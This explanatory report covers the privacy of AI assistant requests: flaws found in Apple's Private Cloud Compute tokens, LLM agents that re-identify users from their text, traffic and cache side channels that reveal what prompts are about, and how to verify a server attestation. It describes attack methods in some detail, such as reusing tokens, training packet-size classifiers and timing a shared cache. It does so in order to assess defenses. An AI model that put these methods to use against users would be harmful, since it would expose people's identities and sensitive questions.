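Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to see whether it followed this design. They worked mainly on a Mac mini with its system protections switched off and confirmed the results on an iPhone that Apple supplies for security research. Pressing Summarize in the Mail app was enough to send an email to PCC. The software selected PCC in the background without notifying the user, and it had no setting to keep all requests on the device. The devices used the published protocol, but the tokens differed from what the researchers expected.

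#### The salt

In Privacy Pass, the internet standard that the tokens are based on, each token contains a random number. In PCC, the number inside an OTT is a hash of the TGT and an extra value called a *salt*:

OTT number = SHA-256(TGT ‖ salt)

Someone who sees only the OTT learns nothing from this, but anyone with all three pieces can repeat the calculation, confirm that the OTT came from the TGT, and work out which requests belong together. Apple's published source code includes the calculation so the server can check that the two tokens match.

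Apple limits the risk by giving the three pieces only to the PCC node that handles the request, so neither the relay operator nor the gateway can make the link. An attacker would need to control the software on a node or extract data from its memory, and could then probably read the prompt too.

Such an attacker can group the requests he has captured without the salt, because each contains the same TGT. With the salt, he could also find the matching OTTs in the gateway's records, including those for requests that other nodes had handled if he also obtained their salts. None of this reveals the user's Apple Account, because the Identity Service signed the TGT blind. But if the loan email is among the linked requests, he can connect the name in it to all of them.

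#### The checks that servers skipped

The researchers then altered the tokens stored on their own devices and watched which requests still went through.

| Change to the tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapped in a TGT, OTTs or both from another Mac | PCC answered |
| Used an OTT after its expiry date | PCC refused |
| Used the same OTT again | PCC answered between two and five times, then refused |
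| Replaced the whole TGT with zeros | PCC refused |
| Replaced the TGT's type, random number and signature with zeros | PCC answered |

The swapped tokens show that the servers did not check whether an OTT came from the TGT beside it, although Apple's documentation described that check. The salt therefore exposed users to a small privacy risk while the check that justified it was not in use.

The published source code contains a signature check, but the live service accepted a TGT with a zeroed signature, so the check appears to have been switched off. Someone who had read only the code would have wrongly expected the live service to reject that TGT.

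Skipping these checks mostly hurts Apple. A person who reuses tokens gets more computing time than Apple intended, and a forged TGT could let him evade anti-abuse measures Apple might add later, but each request still needs a valid OTT to succeed. The researchers also obtained six TGTs in a row for one account and device before reaching a limit. Each TGT allowed about 1,000 requests a day. Dittmar and colleagues report in their conference slides that they sent over 40,000 requests using more than 60 TGTs. The experiments did not let them see another person's prompt or learn who had sent it.

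They reported every finding to Apple before publishing. Apple clarified its documentation but had not changed the protocol or the checks by the time they presented the work on June 30, 2026. Their measurements ended in March, before Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, so they do not show how the servers there treat tokens.

### If the underlying mathematics weakens

Oblivious HTTP and blind-signed tokens both rely on public-key cryptography, which is secure only as long as certain mathematical problems remain hard to solve. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they affect every program that uses these algorithms, however well it is written.

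The companies did not name the algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed whether the findings weaken the affected standards or break them completely. Online fears about RSA and elliptic curves, the two most widely used families of public-key algorithms, are speculation. Only a small group has access to the findings, so nobody else can conclude that PCC's tokens are forgeable or that a relay operator can read encrypted requests, or rule these things out for a particular algorithm.

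According to the statement, the companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards use different mathematics, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic has also published papers on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI describe that work as unrelated, and Johnson reports that it gives no reason to stop using the algorithms.

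If someone broke the method that seals *enc*, the effect would be like stealing the private key of every gateway that used it, and changing keys would not help. The relay operator would be best placed to exploit the break, because it handles each encrypted request and knows the address it came from. It could then read the request as well, without the gateway's cooperation, unless an inner layer of encryption such as PCC's still held.

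Breaking RSA would let people forge tokens and use the service without permission, but it would not reveal who had received which past tokens. The random *r* hides this link whether or not RSA is secure.

Encrypted requests recorded today could be read later if the encryption is broken. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the US National Security Agency's view that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A question about an inherited disease could still be sensitive in ten years, though a loan application may not be. Apple was among eight companies that backed a faster move to post-quantum standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Oblivious HTTP can adopt post-quantum encryption because each key configuration specifies its own algorithm. Tokens are harder to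 replace because NIST's post-quantum signature standards do not provide blind signing.

### What to check

Checking a relay starts with identifying its operator. Apple describes PCC's relay operator as a third party, which is the minimum the protocol needs. Anyone judging another service needs to know who owns the relay and the gateway, and whether one owner pays the other. An outsider can record a phone's traffic to see which server it contacts, but the recording won't show traffic beyond the relay.

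The contract between the relay and gateway operators should forbid them to share logs and limit how long the relay keeps its own. Even with such a contract, a single court order could reach both companies if they are in the same country, and a cloud host that rents machines to both could watch the traffic on each side. The vendor should also be able to explain how phones confirm that they all received the same gateway key.

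The user's own software can reveal her identity despite the relay. Thomson and Wood warn that cookies and login credentials inside a request let the service link it to other requests. If the budgeting app sends one access key for all its customers, that key identifies the developer, but if the app also adds a customer number to each request, anyone who can match that number to the borrower's account can identify her. Signing in to ChatGPT through Siri also identifies her.

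The final check is which traffic the relay covers. If the borrower taps the link in the lender's email, her browser opens it outside PCC, perhaps through iCloud Private Relay. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Find Three Ways Apple Traffic Can Bypass iCloud Private Relay* described connections that avoid that relay, including one that can expose the device's network address to the website. The lender could learn her network address from the click, even though PCC had handled her question about the same email correctly.

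## What can still identify a user behind a relay

Suppose the borrower deletes her name from the lender's email and sends her question through a relay. Unless a further layer such as PCC's protects the text, the company running the model receives a readable email without a name, from an unknown address. It may still be able to identify her, depending on what else the text reveals and what the company can compare it with. Other people, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can't read the text but can still learn something from the size and timing of the encrypted answer.

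### How quickly details add up

*Bits* measure how much a detail narrows down a user's identity. If a fraction *p* of the remaining candidates share a detail, learning it provides log₂(1/*p*) bits, so one bit halves the number of candidates. Singling out one user among a billion takes log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 30 bits.

Suppose the company knows the borrower's country, time zone, language and device type, which are among the details Apple passes to OpenAI with a ChatGPT request. She also writes, "I'm a pharmacist at Lakeside Hospital and my rent just went up." The shares in this table are illustrative, not measured.

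| Detail | Share of remaining candidates who match | Bits | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 50,000,000 |
| Time zone | 1 in 4 | 2.0 | 12,500,000 |
| Language | 1 in 8 | 3.0 | About 1,560,000 |
| Device type | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | About 156,000 |
| Employer | 1 in 5,000 | 12.3 | About 31 |
| Job | 1 in 16 | 4.0 | About 2 |

The four technical details provide about 12.6 bits of identifying information, which leaves her among a city-sized group of people. Her one sentence provides another 16.3 bits and narrows the group to two. Her salary would probably distinguish her from the other person.

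Each share has to be calculated among the people still left. Country and time zone overlap, for instance, so using their shares of the whole billion would count some information twice.

The arithmetic shows only that few people fit the description. Someone still has to find them, which used to take an investigator hours.

### Language models as investigators

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do that work. The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers. They then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. Its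 *recall* (the share of people it correctly identified) was 67%, and its *precision* (the share of its guesses that were right) was 90%.

A second experiment matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts in four steps:

1. A model extracted biographical facts from each person's posts.
2. Software turned each set of facts into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieved the 100 closest candidates.
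3. A model chose the best match or declined to choose.
4. A stronger model checked the match and gave a confidence score, so that the researchers could discard doubtful ones.

At 99% precision, this method found 45% of the people. An older method that compared listed attributes such as cities and employers found 0.1%.

Most differences between assistant prompts and these profiles make the prompts harder to match. The forum users had posted publicly and chosen to link their accounts, so Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures may be too high for people who try to stay anonymous. Every LinkedIn profile also had a matching account to find.

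Another of their experiments used text closer to a chat. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of an AI interviewing 125 scientists about their work. Of the 33 who had discussed past research, the researchers' agent apparently identified nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the true number is uncertain. An agent can also search for the papers scientists publish about their projects, but few pharmacists publish anything about their loans.

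Users are much easier to identify when more of their text is available. When Lermen and colleagues matched people across film forums on Reddit, recall at 90% precision was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for users who had mentioned ten or more. A year of questions from one person gives an investigator much more to match than a single question about a loan.

### Tests on real prompts

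Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of relays in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*. They imagined that an AI company had its customers' past chats on file under their names, and that these customers all switched to a relay on the same day. They then asked whether the company could match the new, anonymous chats to the old accounts.

The researchers used about 172,500 general chats from 25,000 users and about 4,000 coding sessions from 146 developers. The most recent quarter of each collection served as the anonymous chats, and the earlier data served as the company's files. The simplest attack computed an embedding for each anonymous chat and looked for the nearest one on file. The researchers set the threshold for a match so that the attack wrongly matched at most 10% of the people who had no earlier chats.

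At that threshold, the attacks correctly linked at least one chat for 50 to 75% of the developers with earlier sessions, and for up to about 10% of the general users. Random guessing reached at most 5% for developers and 1% for general users. The developers were probably easier to link because there were fewer candidates and people return to the same coding project for months.

For general chats, a match would be weak evidence. Suppose a relay serves 1,000 former customers and 1,000 people who never had an account. The company would correctly link about 100 of the former customers to their old accounts, but it could also link 100 of the others to strangers' accounts.

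The company can also group anonymous chats by author without knowing any names. Pham and colleagues scored such groupings on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their methods scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for crude baselines such as random groups. A name in one chat would probably identify the author of the other chats in its group.

Without earlier chats to compare, identification is harder. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,916 masked ChatGPT sessions from a group of at most 12 people. A model picked out 30 conversations with private details, and an agent with web access searched for the people behind them. The agent correctly named one person. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group.

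A chat website can expose a user's identity without any of this effort. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined 13 AI chat platforms that leaked the prompt or the title of a conversation to tracking companies. On eight of them, at least one tracking company also received the email address the user had registered with. These leaks happen on the website, so a relay between the website and the model doesn't prevent them.

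### What an encrypted answer reveals

Assistants usually *stream* their answers, sending each word or fragment as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of text + a constant

Someone watching the connection sees a sequence of packet sizes and pauses. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that in 2024 Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

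The observer could be the café owner, the user's internet provider or the relay operator, all of whom know her network address. If they can also infer that she is asking about debt, they have linked her to the topic, which the relay was supposed to prevent. Basic Oblivious HTTP offers some protection because it delivers the answer in one piece, so the relay operator sees only the total size and the delay. Streaming the answer through a relay removes that protection.

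#### The Whisper Leak experiment

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer could pick out one sensitive topic. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions once each. They recorded the encrypted answers and trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing, keeping a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing.

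The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 100% is perfect. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an observer could catch a fifth of those conversations for the same 17 models without any false alarms.

That projection is less certain than it sounds. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 11,716 unrelated questions could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about one in 3,900, at 95% confidence. With one target among 10,000 conversations, that rate would produce about 13 false alarms for every conversation correctly flagged. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) also cautions that the precision figures are projections limited by the data. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and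 an internet provider could collect far more than two researchers did.

#### Padding, batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never responded. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of meaningless text to each streamed message, which disguises the length of the real text.

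The researchers measured this defense and two others on GPT-4o-mini, a model on which the attack was especially hard to stop:

| Defense | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times as much traffic |

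Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to be practical, even though 92.9% is still a high score. It helps that sensitive conversations are rare. For one model that scored 93.4% in the main experiment, an observer trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations would have had a projected precision of only 2.3%. Batching worked better on most of the other models tested, and groups of five tokens removed most of the risk.

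In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps in the defenses. Of the seven common ways of deploying a model that they examined, only one had full protection. They explain that most companies building on someone else's model can't add padding themselves, because they would have to change how the answers are streamed. The developer of the budgeting app may be in that position.

Their attack also tried to recover the conversation. The attacker first uses the same app as an ordinary customer and records many conversations along with their traffic. The attacker then finds the recordings most similar to the victim's traffic and has a language model write text that would produce the same traffic pattern. On medical and legal apps, this recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. A reconstruction counted as a success if its meaning was at least 50% similar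 to the original, so it could get the subject right but still have details wrong, such as the amount of a loan.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test on ten models run by the researchers. Using only the encrypted answers, classifiers identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as a summary or a piece of code, 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy was still 59% without packet sizes and 60% without timing, so a defense that hides only one of them would still expose much of this information. The test used only 60 different prompts, all from those six categories. Real conversations are more varied, and commercial services may add padding that this setup lacked.

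### Leaks through a shared cache

Other customers of an AI service can sometimes learn about a prompt without seeing any of its traffic. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an app's standing instructions, so a provider can save time by keeping the model's intermediate results for that text and reusing them. *CacheProbe* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this by sending guesses and timing the first token of each answer. A fast response suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The attacker can then extend a correct guess piece by piece.

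The lender would be well placed to try this because he wrote the email. If he put a unique reference number near the top of each offer, he could infer from a fast response that this borrower had shown the offer to her assistant. He would also need to reproduce everything the app puts before the email and send his guess before the provider cleared the cache.

According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the risk of a timing leak from a shared cache depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the system is, so it varies between services. *Mirage* (2026) explains that giving each user a separate cache stops the leak but loses the time saved by sharing. Hiding the leak completely with delays would make cached answers about as slow as the slowest uncached ones, which would remove the cache's speed benefit.

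If the budgeting app sends all its requests through one account, separating caches by account doesn't separate its customers from each other. Behind a relay, the provider may not know which user sent a request, so it can't separate caches by user either. The phone could instead attach a new random label to each conversation, so that the provider reuses results only within that conversation. The label would link the conversation's messages, but later messages usually repeat the earlier text, which already links them.

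### Removing names and separating sessions

Users can try to remove identifying details before the text leaves the phone. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) proposes software that replaces names and other personal details, then restores the originals in the answer. Its guarantee covers only the details the software detects, and a reader can still draw conclusions from the context. If the software replaced "Lakeside Hospital" but left the borrower's job, rent and salary, she might still be identifiable.

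Pham and colleagues tested their attacks against two rewriting tools, one that made every prompt more formal and one that replaced identifiers with placeholders and removed stylistic quirks such as emoji and catchphrases. Neither made much difference. An attacker needs to link only one of a user's chats to identify her, so a tool has to succeed on all of them. They also tried adding text to mislead the attacker's embedding model about the topic. This made grouping less accurate but barely affected identification, and a company that knew about the trick could look for the added text.

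People aren't reliable judges of what to remove either. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

Starting a new session for each subject keeps the borrower's questions about her loan apart from those about her health. But the assistant then can't use what it learned earlier, so she has to explain her circumstances again, and those explanations often identify her. Separate sessions also don't prevent the grouping that Pham and colleagues demonstrated, since their attacks worked on separate chats.

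Sending less text is more promising. The phone's model could process the email and send the larger model only the question of whether 36% interest and a $300 fee are reasonable for a two-year loan of $5,000. Many people could have asked that question. But the phone's model would select what to send, and it might leave out an important clause.

### Whether a relay is still worth having

Personal documents in a prompt can identify the user even when a relay hides their IP address. Servan-Schreiber rejects Oblivious HTTP for such prompts, comparing it to wearing a mask with your ID pinned to your forehead. The contents may also be sensitive even when the reader doesn't know whose they are.

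Ken Liu and Erik Chi, who also have an interest in the answer because they built a chat service that separates prompts from their senders, partly disagree. In Brave's podcast interview *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Liu accepts that anonymity does little for someone who uploads a CV and then has an hour of therapy with the model, but he says other questions are sensitive only because of who is asking. Many people in a city might ask where to get antidepressants, and the question reveals little unless the company knows which of them sent it. He argues that without account details, a company would find it very hard to profile one person over the years.

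The experiments support a weaker version of that claim. A company can link all the chats in a customer's account with certainty and almost no effort. If the customer uses a relay instead, the company has to choose to analyze the text, and it will make many mistakes, at least with general chats. Keeping chats separate also makes identification harder, because an investigator has less text to match in each one. The protection is weakest for people who return to the same distinctive subject, as the developers did.

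A relay is useful to the borrower if she asks a general question about interest rates. If she sends the whole email, she also needs a way to hide its text from the company running the model.

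## Verifying an attestation before sending a prompt

Attested inference can hide the loan email from the company running the model, but only if the phone checks the server before sending it. If the phone encrypts the email to the wrong key, no later check can undo that. The procedure below is for a server like the one Asad and Grunseid tested, with an Intel processor and NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). The details differ for other hardware.

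### From startup to encrypted prompt

1. The server starts the TEE. Before each layer of software runs, the hardware or the layer below hashes it and adds the hash to a running measurement. The layers might be the firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the model.
2. Software inside the TEE generates a key pair. It keeps the private key in protected memory and offers the public key, *K*, to clients.
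3. The phone picks a long random number, called the *challenge*, and sends it to the server.
4. The TEE hashes *K* together with the challenge. The processor signs a report containing this hash, the measurement, the version of its own firmware and whether debugging is switched on.
5. Each GPU signs its own report, which covers its firmware and whether its protected mode is on.
6. The phone checks the reports.
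7. If every check passes, the phone encrypts the email to *K* and sends it.

The running measurement in step 1 works like this, where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings:

new measurement = H(old measurement ‖ H(next layer))

Software can add to the measurement but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious layer can't erase the evidence that it loaded. The server has to load the same layers in the same order to reach the value the phone expects.

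The phone's decision in steps 6 and 7 comes down to one condition:

```
send the prompt, encrypted to K, only if:
    the processor's signature leads back to Intel
    and each GPU's signature leads back to NVIDIA
    and the processor's report contains H(K ‖ my challenge)
    and neither manufacturer has revoked a key involved
    and the firmware is recent enough and debugging is off
    and the measurement appears in the public log
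otherwise: send nothing
```

Leaving out any one of these checks lets an attacker in:

| Check left out | What the phone would accept |
|---|---|
| Processor's signature | A report invented by an ordinary computer with no TEE |
| GPU's report | A real TEE that hands the email to a GPU whose memory the host can read |
| Challenge | An old report for a key that someone has since stolen |
| *K* in the report | A real server's report alongside an attacker's key |
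| Revocation | A report signed with a key that an attacker extracted from a chip |
| Firmware version and debugging | A real TEE with a known flaw, or one that lets the host read its memory for debugging |
| Public log | A real TEE running software that saves every prompt |

Checking *K* is easy to overlook because everything else can be genuine. An attacker between the phone and an honest server could forward the phone's challenge, receive a valid report and pass it back with their own public key. The phone would then verify the honest server but encrypt the email to the attacker.

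The log check matters because a TEE protects whatever software it runs. If that software copies prompts to a disk in another country, the hardware still prevents the host from interfering with it.

A challenge requires the phone to exchange messages with a particular server before it can send the prompt. A service can avoid this wait by putting an expiry time in the signed report, but a stolen key then remains useful until that time. Revocation works only if the phone has a recent list of revoked keys. Someone who can block updates to the list could keep a stolen key in use, so the phone should also refuse to send the prompt when its list is too old.

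The software in the TEE can check the GPUs before using them, so the phone doesn't have to check every chip itself. The phone can rely on that software because the measurement includes it. PCC nodes similarly validate other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device, according to a list of topics in Apple's security guide, archived by ConductAtlas. This saves the phone work, but a bug in the checking code could let the email reach a server that the phone would have rejected.

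### Looking up the measurement in a log

A phone must be able to confirm that a transparency log contains a measurement without downloading the whole log. Many logs allow this by using a tree of hashes. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the *root*, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighboring hash at each level, and the phone recomputes the root. For *n* entries, this takes about log₂(*n*) hashes, or about 20 for a million entries.

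The operator signs the log's root, so it can't later deny publishing it. But it could still show this borrower's phone one log and researchers another. To prevent that, phones and researchers need a way to confirm that they have the same log, just as a relay's users need to confirm that they all have the same gateway key.

A log entry prevents the operator from using the software secretly or later denying that it existed, but it doesn't mean that anyone has approved the software. For PCC, Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates became available. A phone could therefore send the loan email to software that no outsider has yet been able to inspect. If that software leaked prompts, researchers would find the evidence only after the email had been sent.

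### Who runs the check

The borrower's own device has to verify the attestation. If the budgeting app sends the email to its developer's server, and that server does the verification, the developer has already received the readable text. The check then protects the borrower only from companies that handle the email after the developer.

Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, describe open-source software from Google that lets developers build the attestation check into an app. The app connects to an attested server, then encrypts each prompt so that only that server can read it. The user still has to trust the app, because an update could remove the check without changing anything on the screen.

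The client must also check that the measurements and firmware versions are acceptable, and it can delegate this check to a separate verification service. Lugani and Narjala report that customers of one Google Cloud product can use Intel's service, so that Google isn't vouching for its own machines. If the server has an Intel processor, the customer already has to trust Intel, so using its service adds no new company to trust, but it also provides no independent check on Intel.

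The timing of the check is just as important. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, describes a service that the AI company Cohere launched in September. Cohere registers the approved hardware and software values with Intel, whose service checks a machine against them when it boots. A Cohere director told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens once at boot or with every request.

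A check at boot doesn't by itself show a customer that her prompt is going to the machine that passed. An attestation report that arrives with the answer can reveal a problem, but too late to protect that prompt. The customer should ask whether her own software verifies a report containing the server's key before it sends the first prompt.

### From a measurement to what the software does

A measurement contains no information about whether the software deletes the loan email. To connect the two, someone has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the measurement that phones accept:

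H(Build(*source code*)) = *M*

This comparison works only if the build is *reproducible*, meaning the same source code always produces the same file, byte for byte. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because the compiler includes the time, a folder name or some other detail of the machine it runs on. A researcher whose build doesn't match therefore can't tell whether the cause is a hidden change or a harmless timestamp.

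PCC doesn't offer this direct connection. Apple publishes the finished programs, or *binaries*, and researchers can confirm that these match the measurements in the log. But Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple hasn't released the full source code, that outsiders can't reproduce the builds, and that the binaries lack *symbols*, the names programmers give to parts of a program. Researchers must therefore work out what the software does from its machine instructions.

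Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for inspecting releases, checking the log's consistency, and running the PCC software in a virtual machine on a Mac. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has also released the source code of several important components, including ones that check server attestations, enforce the transparency rules on the user's device, and filter logs so they don't accidentally disclose data. Outside researchers have found problems, including a flaw for which Apple paid a researcher $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026).

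A person can read the code correctly and still be wrong about how the service behaves, as the skipped signature check on PCC's tokens showed. A configuration setting may have switched that check off. The guide's topic list includes settings that Apple can change while a PCC node is running. Someone judging an attested service should ask which settings the attestation covers and what the others can change.

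### PCC's five requirements

Reading the software is most useful when the designers have stated what it must do. Apple set five requirements for PCC:

- *Stateless computation.* PCC may use the email only to answer the request and must keep nothing afterwards. The program that runs the model deletes the data when it finishes. Each PCC node also creates new random keys for its storage whenever it restarts and never saves them, so nobody can read data left over from before the restart.
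- *Enforceable guarantees.* Technical measures must enforce the privacy promises, without depending on parts of the data center that outsiders can't analyze. A PCC node runs only code that Apple has signed, and it can't load additional code while running.
- *No privileged runtime access.* Apple's staff must have no way around the protections, even during an outage. The nodes have no remote login, debugging tools or general logging system. Only certain predefined records can leave them.
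- *Non-targetability.* An attacker must not be able to single out one user without attacking the whole system. The relay and the random choice of nodes help with this, and so do hardware inspections. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, then checks the server again at the data center while an outside observer monitors the process.
- *Verifiable transparency.* Researchers must be able to test these promises and confirm that the live service runs the software they tested.

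An attestation cannot verify all of the requirements. A measurement can identify the program that deletes the email, but it cannot show whether someone tampered with the server on its way to the data center. The borrower depends on Apple's inspections, and on the people who audit them, to detect such tampering.

### Extending PCC to Google Cloud

Until 2026, PCC ran only on servers that Apple had built around its own chips. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes a version on Google Cloud in which Intel's processors isolate the virtual machines, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs protect the model's computations, and Google's Titan chip checks the hardware and the startup process.

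Apple no longer makes the chips or controls the building, so it added protections against the companies that do. It requires at least two independent vendors to vouch for the software on any component that could leak user data if compromised. A dishonest chip manufacturer could forge its own signature, but it would also need the other vendor's. This is safer than relying on a single manufacturer, but it offers less protection against a government that could compel both vendors. Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American companies.

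Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google Cloud hardware that PCC uses. If an attacker bought an Intel processor, opened it in a laboratory and extracted its signing key, the key would be genuine, but the processor wouldn't be in Apple's record. The record stops this attack only if something checks it before the phone sends the email, and Apple's June announcement doesn't specify whether the phone itself does the check.

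Apple also includes the host's software in the trusted computing base and applies its transparency rules to it. Most users of confidential computing instead treat the host's operating system as untrusted and rely on the hardware to keep it out. Apple takes a different approach because an attacker who controls the host may still learn secrets through *side channels*, such as the time that operations take or how they use shared parts of the chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla report that Apple and Google developed the host's software together as open source so that outsiders could inspect it.

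Inside the protected area, Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input. An attacker who used a malicious request to take over the program processing it would still have to break into that virtual machine to reach the keys. Google can't approve PCC software on its own, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

#### What Apple has published since June

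Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview. It also promised to publish all the binaries, give researchers access to live PCC nodes in a research mode, and update its security guide later in the year.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms and policies, captured an expanded guide on July 7. The guide's list of topics covers attestation, the log and the source code in detail but does not mention Google Cloud. ConductAtlas captured another version on August 14 and had recorded no changes to it by its last check on October 21.

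The July list includes a "research variant" for studying PCC more closely. It appears among the tools for running PCC software on a researcher's own Mac, so it doesn't show that researchers can access live nodes on Google Cloud. Anyone relying on those nodes should look in the current guide for the nodes' binaries, the hardware record and the rules for combining the two vendors' attestations.

An audit report that Apple (2026) published doesn't fill the gap. In it, the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its controls over the system that provisions PCC. The report covers May 2025 to April 2026, a period that ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

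### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs Gemini models for its own assistant features in a similar system called Private AI Compute. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the original design, in which a phone connects through a third-party relay to a server in an AMD TEE, and each side verifies the other's software. That server then contacts the servers that run the model on Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Google described the TPU platform's protections as comparable to those of a typical TEE.

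The phone directly checked only the server it connected to. Google's internal systems checked the other servers against a private list of accepted values and gave a secret key to those that passed. The borrower therefore had to trust Google to run those checks honestly, even though the system was meant to keep her data from Google.

In 2025, Google published hashes of the server programs before using them and allowed outside auditors to examine the programs and source code. It planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence too, but had not yet done so. The Hacker News (2025) reports that one auditor, the security company NCC Group, found a way to identify users under certain conditions by using timing in the relay, not a weakness in the TEE. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would make the timing hard to interpret.

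Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that in September 2026 Google published an updated technical brief on the system, a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. She adds that devices will be able to verify that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data.

#### Adding a memory

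Private AI Compute previously erased everything when a task ended. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a plan to give each user an encrypted database in the cloud so that an assistant can remember earlier conversations on any of their devices.

Only the user's devices will hold the keys to her database. When the assistant needs something from it, her device will open an encrypted channel to a TEE, which will decrypt the data, answer the request, save anything new and encrypt the database again. Someone who steals the stored database without the keys should be unable to read it.

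The memory makes each check by the phone more important. An attacker who controls a server the phone accepts gets the loan email and, if the phone also unlocks the user's memory there, could get whatever the server decrypts, perhaps including last year's questions about her health. The phone would have to verify the software every time it unlocked the database, since a safe version in September could be replaced by a seriously flawed one in December.

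Like Google, Apple has moved away from a completely stateless design. Its guide covers an agent that can carry a limited amount of information from one request to the next over the same connection. This is much less than permanent memory, but "stateless" needs a precise definition for Apple's system too.

### Meta's Private Processing

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summarizing unread messages. WhatsApp normally encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, and Meta wanted the AI features to preserve that protection. As Meta described the design, a phone uses anonymous credentials and a third-party relay to reach a TEE, then checks the TEE's attestation before sending any messages.

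Meta decides what software the TEE runs, but another company keeps the log of accepted measurements. Meta would therefore have to enlist or deceive that company to show one user a different log. Meta also said it would give researchers the binaries and publish the source code of some components, including the code that checks attestations. The system is designed not to keep messages after a session ends.

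The three systems compare as follows:

| | PCC | Private AI Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the software | Apple, including on Google Cloud | Google | Meta |
| What outsiders can inspect | The log, binaries and some source code | The public software record, technical brief and audit results | The log, binaries and some source code, under Meta's 2025 plan |
| What remains after a task | No user data, apart from limited information that one agent carries between requests | Nothing in the original design; an encrypted memory is planned | No messages after the session |

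In all three systems, the company offering the service also approves the software and writes the phone's checking code. Users can't choose their own list of acceptable software, but they can find out when their phones use some of these systems. Pixel phones list Private AI Compute requests in their network logs, according to Google's brief, and Apple's devices can produce a report on their PCC requests.

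### What the protection costs

A provider might argue that attested inference is too slow or expensive. Measurements on current hardware don't support this for most uses. They compare the number of tokens a system processes per second with the protection on and off:

| Hardware and task | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| One NVIDIA B200 GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Four B200 GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
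| Eight B200 GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| B200 GPUs with unsuitable software or workloads | 30–40% |
| Training a model on eight B200 GPUs | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA H100 GPU, an older model | 4–8% |
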